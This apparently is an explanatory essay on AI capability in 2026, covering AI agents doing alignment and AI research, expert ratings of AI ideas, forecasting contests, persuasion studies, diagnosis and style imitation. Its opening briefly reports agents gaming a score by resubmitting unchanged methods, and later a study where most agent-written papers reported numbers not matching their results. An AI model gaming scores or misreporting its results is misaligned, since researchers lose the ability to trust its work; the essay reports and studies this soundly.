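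The agents' methods were mostly variations on published ones. Of their proposals for reducing flattery, 98% involved training the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that built on earlier work. That is sensible when the aim is a high score, but not very original. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from those attempts.

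Some safety research has no reliable score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automating such research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

AI companies have sometimes tested their systems' research by submitting papers to conferences. In 2025 Sakana AI sent three AI-written papers to a workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS, a major AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

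Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used a better test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

- The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits, and control each one by changing the numbers inside the model.
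- The "TabPFN" question asked for an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. It had to stay silent when a change did no harm.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

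The reviews were much less favourable:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The Personas paper got its best mark for originality, and both sets of authors said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed signals don't show that every signal will fail.

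The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It tested its ideas on a few hand-picked traits. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the work, found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet neither agent started over with a new approach. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

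A repeat of the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a dataset with a real change in it, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The original authors had worked for months with far more computing power, so the test does not show what they could have done in six days. But the agents would probably not have succeeded with more time, since they did not use the money they had and the main complaints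 were about their choices.

In October, *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested agents on a larger number of problems in the computational and physical sciences. It gave each agent a recent paper and a direction for follow-up research suggested by the paper's author, so the agent didn't have to think of its own question. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all three standards of honesty, completeness and scientific quality. Only 21 met the honesty standard, which requires, among other things, that the reported numbers match the recorded results. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and failing one criterion meant failing the whole standard, so some good human papers might fail too.

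### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement on a smaller scale. It picked 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

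The researcher was easy to beat at these moments. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, a model would win less than half the time overall as long as at least a third of the researchers' choices were strong, which seems likely at Anthropic.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back much. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up AI research a great deal without having better ideas than the best researchers.

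### Are AI research ideas as good as they look?

Experts can overrate an AI's research idea before anyone has tried it. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked experts to rate ideas for research on language models without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how the system produced 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The AI ideas were therefore the ones the system itself ranked highest.

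For the follow-up, Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, some from experts and some from the AI. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. The average ratings changed as follows, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
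| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The AI ideas no longer scored higher, but the difference was too small to show that the human ideas were better.

Reviewers can only guess whether an untested idea will work, and they seem to have overestimated how well the AI's ideas would work. Experts who rated Co-Scientist's untested biomedical hypotheses may have made the same mistake.

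Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The newer studies don't repeat the whole experiment. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) tests whether AI ideas as a group resemble the ideas in published papers, not whether the AI ideas work.

Chen and colleagues had an AI judge rate the novelty of ideas for addressing two of the alignment failures they studied. The agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42, about as novel as the human ideas, which scored 36 and 41. When the agents had to keep proposing methods until the judge found one novel enough, their scores rose to 64 and 66. These more novel methods did at least as well on the tests the agents were optimizing for. On a separate safety audit, one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

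In October, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) described agents that chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a conference's main track, and gave them low scores for novelty. Nobody had checked the AI reviewers' ratings against human decisions. The best test would be to have experts carry out ideas from both a model such as GPT-6 Astra and leading researchers.

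### How much research does AI do at the AI companies?

Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

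Anthropic compiled the figures from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders cannot easily check them. The figures also measure who did the work, not its quality. A routine repair that Claude completes from one instruction could count as work it led, just as an important experiment could.

OpenAI has used different milestones. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might plausibly have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the "intern" can do well-defined tasks that would take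 a skilled researcher several days, under human direction. More than half of successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a researcher worked. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that the figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean each researcher had gained three colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

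Estimates of the effect on progress are much less certain. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that people struggle to make such estimates accurately. But METR also criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

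In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That can be true even if AI does a great deal of the work. Suppose writing code and running experiments take up half the time on a project, and choosing questions and judging results take up the other half. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still spend as long on the other half.

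## Does AI surpass top experts in forecasting, persuasion, medicine and writing?

By late 2026, AI roughly matched the best human forecasters and was beating expert persuaders in text chats. Most of its advantage in both fields seems to come from speed and volume. The evidence from medicine and writing is narrower. AI outperforms individual doctors on very hard cases, and readers prefer its short imitations of prize-winning authors to those by trained writers.

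### The first AI to win a Metaculus Cup

Forecasting allows a clean comparison because nobody knows the answers in advance and the outcomes later show who was right. Each season the forecasting site Metaculus holds a Cup with about fifty questions about future events. In summer 2026, for example, entrants predicted whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what Brent crude oil would cost. The entrants whose forecasts were most accurate for longest won the most points.

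On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

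The people it beat were good, but not necessarily the best in the world. They competed for a share of $5,000, a small reward for four months of forecasting. The scoring also favours bots, because they can update their forecasts at any hour, unlike people with jobs.

Luck matters a lot in a contest with so few questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Two people finished ahead of the best AI in the spring Cup, and Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

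### Ten professionals against the bots

A tournament in early 2026 had a stronger human team. Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with the best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scored the teams against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy.

The bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals won narrowly, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the previous tournament of this kind, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03.

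Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, although Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the team result. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, so the bots' near-draw depended partly on combining several of them. The tournament stopped accepting forecasts in mid-April, months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the bots of late 2026 may well be better.

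### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI benefits from being able to look up many numbers. The other half come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

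*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, explains how the scoring works, which makes the size of Cassi's lead easier to judge. Scoring starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you give 80% to an event that happens, your Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

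For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price. The average of these differences, d, is negative for a forecaster who does better than the market. ForecastBench then turns it into an index on which higher is better:

index = (1 − √(C + d)) × 100,

where C is the market's average Brier score, about 0.077 in August 2026.

| Forecaster | d | Index |
|---|---|---|
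| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price they were shown | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Copying scores slightly worse than the market because forecasters saw a price ten days older than the one that sets the standard.

Cassi and the superforecasters both started from a price set by a crowd and improved on it by about five points. After Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested, none of the 527 had clearly beaten the market, and 442 had clearly done worse. The one-point gap at the top between Cassi and the superforecasters is therefore very weak evidence that either is the better forecaster.

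The human scores are also old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions with one another, and randomised trials have found that teams predict better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to defend them, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute itself lists its reliance on the 2024 survey as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

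Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest rates about as well as the market, but superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI at one point put it below 90%. But a 90% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0, so this one success is hardly decisive.

### Research at machine speed

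Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but has the great advantage that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. This lets it do a full analysis where a person, short of time, would often have to rely on judgement. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

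According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes.

Speed may also explain some of the money bots have made. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money. A program that checks hundreds of markets a week can find many mistaken prices without judging any one question better than a top forecaster would.

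The best human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Daniel Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. He suspects that the remaining uncertainty is mostly chance. If he is right, AI could match the best forecasters and then stop improving at forecasting, however intelligent it became. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues make teams as equal as possible to keep results uncertain. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

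### Debate champions and fundraisers

AI's lead is much clearer in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. The researchers work at universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they were not evaluating their own product.

Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The persuaders' effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their starting views.

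The researchers gave the human experts good conditions. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, practised on real participants and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

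| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

None of the 275 debaters and members of the public was more persuasive than the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, the highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same studies.

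### More words or better ones?

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of training with a tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Their effect was about one point larger with the training, a difference that could be due to chance.

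The AI still beat the trained debaters by 4.1 points when there was no limit on how much it could write, but its lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length.

The likely reason is the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a group was extremely well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

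So the AI won mainly because it could deliver more information, and it was not noticeably better at choosing what to write. But even at human speed, it drew with champion debaters who had prepared for weeks and then trained against it.

The study's rules may have held the human experts back a little. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and debaters normally speak aloud. The participants were also strangers who never met face to face. An experienced politician, or a friend the listener trusts, might do better than any of these experts.

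### Do the effects last?

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to the canvassers and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again in September 2026, usually about ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI ahead by only 1.5 points. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

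These results bear on a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that superintelligence is near. They named forecasting and persuasion as two areas where people are already close to the limit of what is possible, and predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

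The forecasting half of the prediction still held at the end of 2026, because AI had reached parity without a clear lead. The persuasion half looks weaker, because AI was more than three times as effective as professionals at persuading people to give away a bonus, which costs them money. However, donating up to £1 to a good cause is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over your savings or voting for something that would harm you, so Kapoor and Narayanan could reasonably say that nobody has tested the kind of persuasion they meant.

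### One doctor or a whole hospital?

AI's best results in medicine come from diagnosing hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models significantly outperform individual physicians on these cases. It attributes the result to the breadth of medicine, which no one person can master. A family doctor makes an initial assessment and refers the patient to the right specialist, who orders advanced tests and makes the final diagnosis. A language model has some knowledge of every specialty, so it can do the work of both.

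For the same reason, the comparison is generous to AI. A patient with a baffling illness would normally see several specialists, who could consult one another and look things up. The paper discusses whether a model should be compared with one physician or with a hospital-like team. The team is the right comparison for judging whether AI surpasses the best experts. If a model beats a lung specialist on a case that turns out to be a rare blood disease, it has shown breadth, but a blood specialist might have recognised the disease at once.

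Published cases are also easier in one way than real patients, because someone has already found the answer and knows which details matter. A fairer test would give a model and a team of specialists the same undiagnosed patients and let the team work as it normally does.

### Writing in someone else's style

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Chakrabarty and colleagues, is the best-known comparison in writing and tested whether AI can imitate great authors. It compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programmes. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Nobel laureates. Readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose which was better written or closer to the author's style.

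The models wrote either from a prompt or after fine-tuning (extra training) on an author's books. Both the 28 readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

The general readers preferred AI's writing by a wider margin than the trained readers did. So the size of AI's lead depends partly on who is judging, unlike the correctness of a proof. Nobody can settle which group was right, because good writing has no standard independent of readers.

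The comparison also leaves out most of what makes an author great. The human writers were skilled, but they were imitating prize-winners, not prize-winners themselves. A 450-word passage is too short to show whether a writer can build a plot or keep a character convincing over a whole novel. The task was to copy another author's style, using that author's books as training material, and a model could do this perfectly and still be unable to write anything that later authors would want to imitate.

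### Why did mathematics and programming come first?

Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a program can grade a model's attempts, as Lean does with proofs and test cases do with code. AI should therefore overtake people first in mathematics and programming, and it has advanced further in those fields than in any other.

Forecasting fits the pattern too. Every forecast can be checked against what happens, but that can take months. To avoid the wait, developers give a bot only the information available before some past event and ask it to forecast the outcome. They can then change its instructions and repeat the question as often as they like, according to Hindustan Times. Human forecasters can't practise repeatedly on the same past event because they remember how it turned out. The method works only if the model did not learn the outcome in training, so developers have to choose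 events that happened after its training data ends.

Persuasion fits less well. AI was already beating elite debaters around the end of 2025, months before it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models with a suitable prompt and did not train them to persuade. The AI's main advantage was that it could write a lot very quickly, and it would have that advantage in any text conversation.

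Easy checking is also a poor explanation for AI's success at short pieces of fluent prose, since no program can check whether a paragraph is good. Language models begin their training by learning to predict the next word of existing texts, and imitating an author's style is close to that task. Easy checking is still a good explanation for AI's progress on long chains of reasoning.

### Will the ability spread?

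Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof will spread widely. In a post quoted by thezvi, he wrote that they should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't enriched enough for a weapon, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

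Understanding AI raised the opposite possibility, that a model could be brilliant at mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, but it did not claim to have tested this. It also noted that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work that makes AI models more capable, so AI progress could speed up even if models never learned to plan a wedding.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only work that can be tested, and a wedding is very hard to test. The couple may not know what they want until they see it, the guests have different tastes, and nobody can repeat the day with another caterer to find out whether it would have gone better. The remaining dispute is about how much of people's work could be turned into a test, and whether a model that practises on tested work also gets better at the rest.

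Forecasting is good evidence that ability spreads from one testable field to another. Forecasting bots run on the same general-purpose models that write proofs and programs, and much of their improvement has come from AI companies making those models larger and better. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future used to think language models were the wrong tool because they seemed unable to produce insights near the limits of human knowledge. He changed his mind partly because they had begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

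AI does worse on forecasting questions that are harder to score, such as conditional questions. For example, if the question is how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash, nobody can learn the answer if the Democrats lose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected AI to improve gradually but thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar weakness in AI research, where it did much worse without a fixed score to aim for.

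AI is also untested on questions about the distant future. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to check. Progress in AI itself has been hard for everyone to predict. In early summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and few of them foresaw the Riemann proof.

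Researchers may find ways to test some of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what difference it made, and they can repeat this as often as they like. An AI could in principle practise cause and effect this way thousands of times. But researchers can't rerun a real economy, so it would still be uncertain whether an AI that had mastered the game could give a government good advice.
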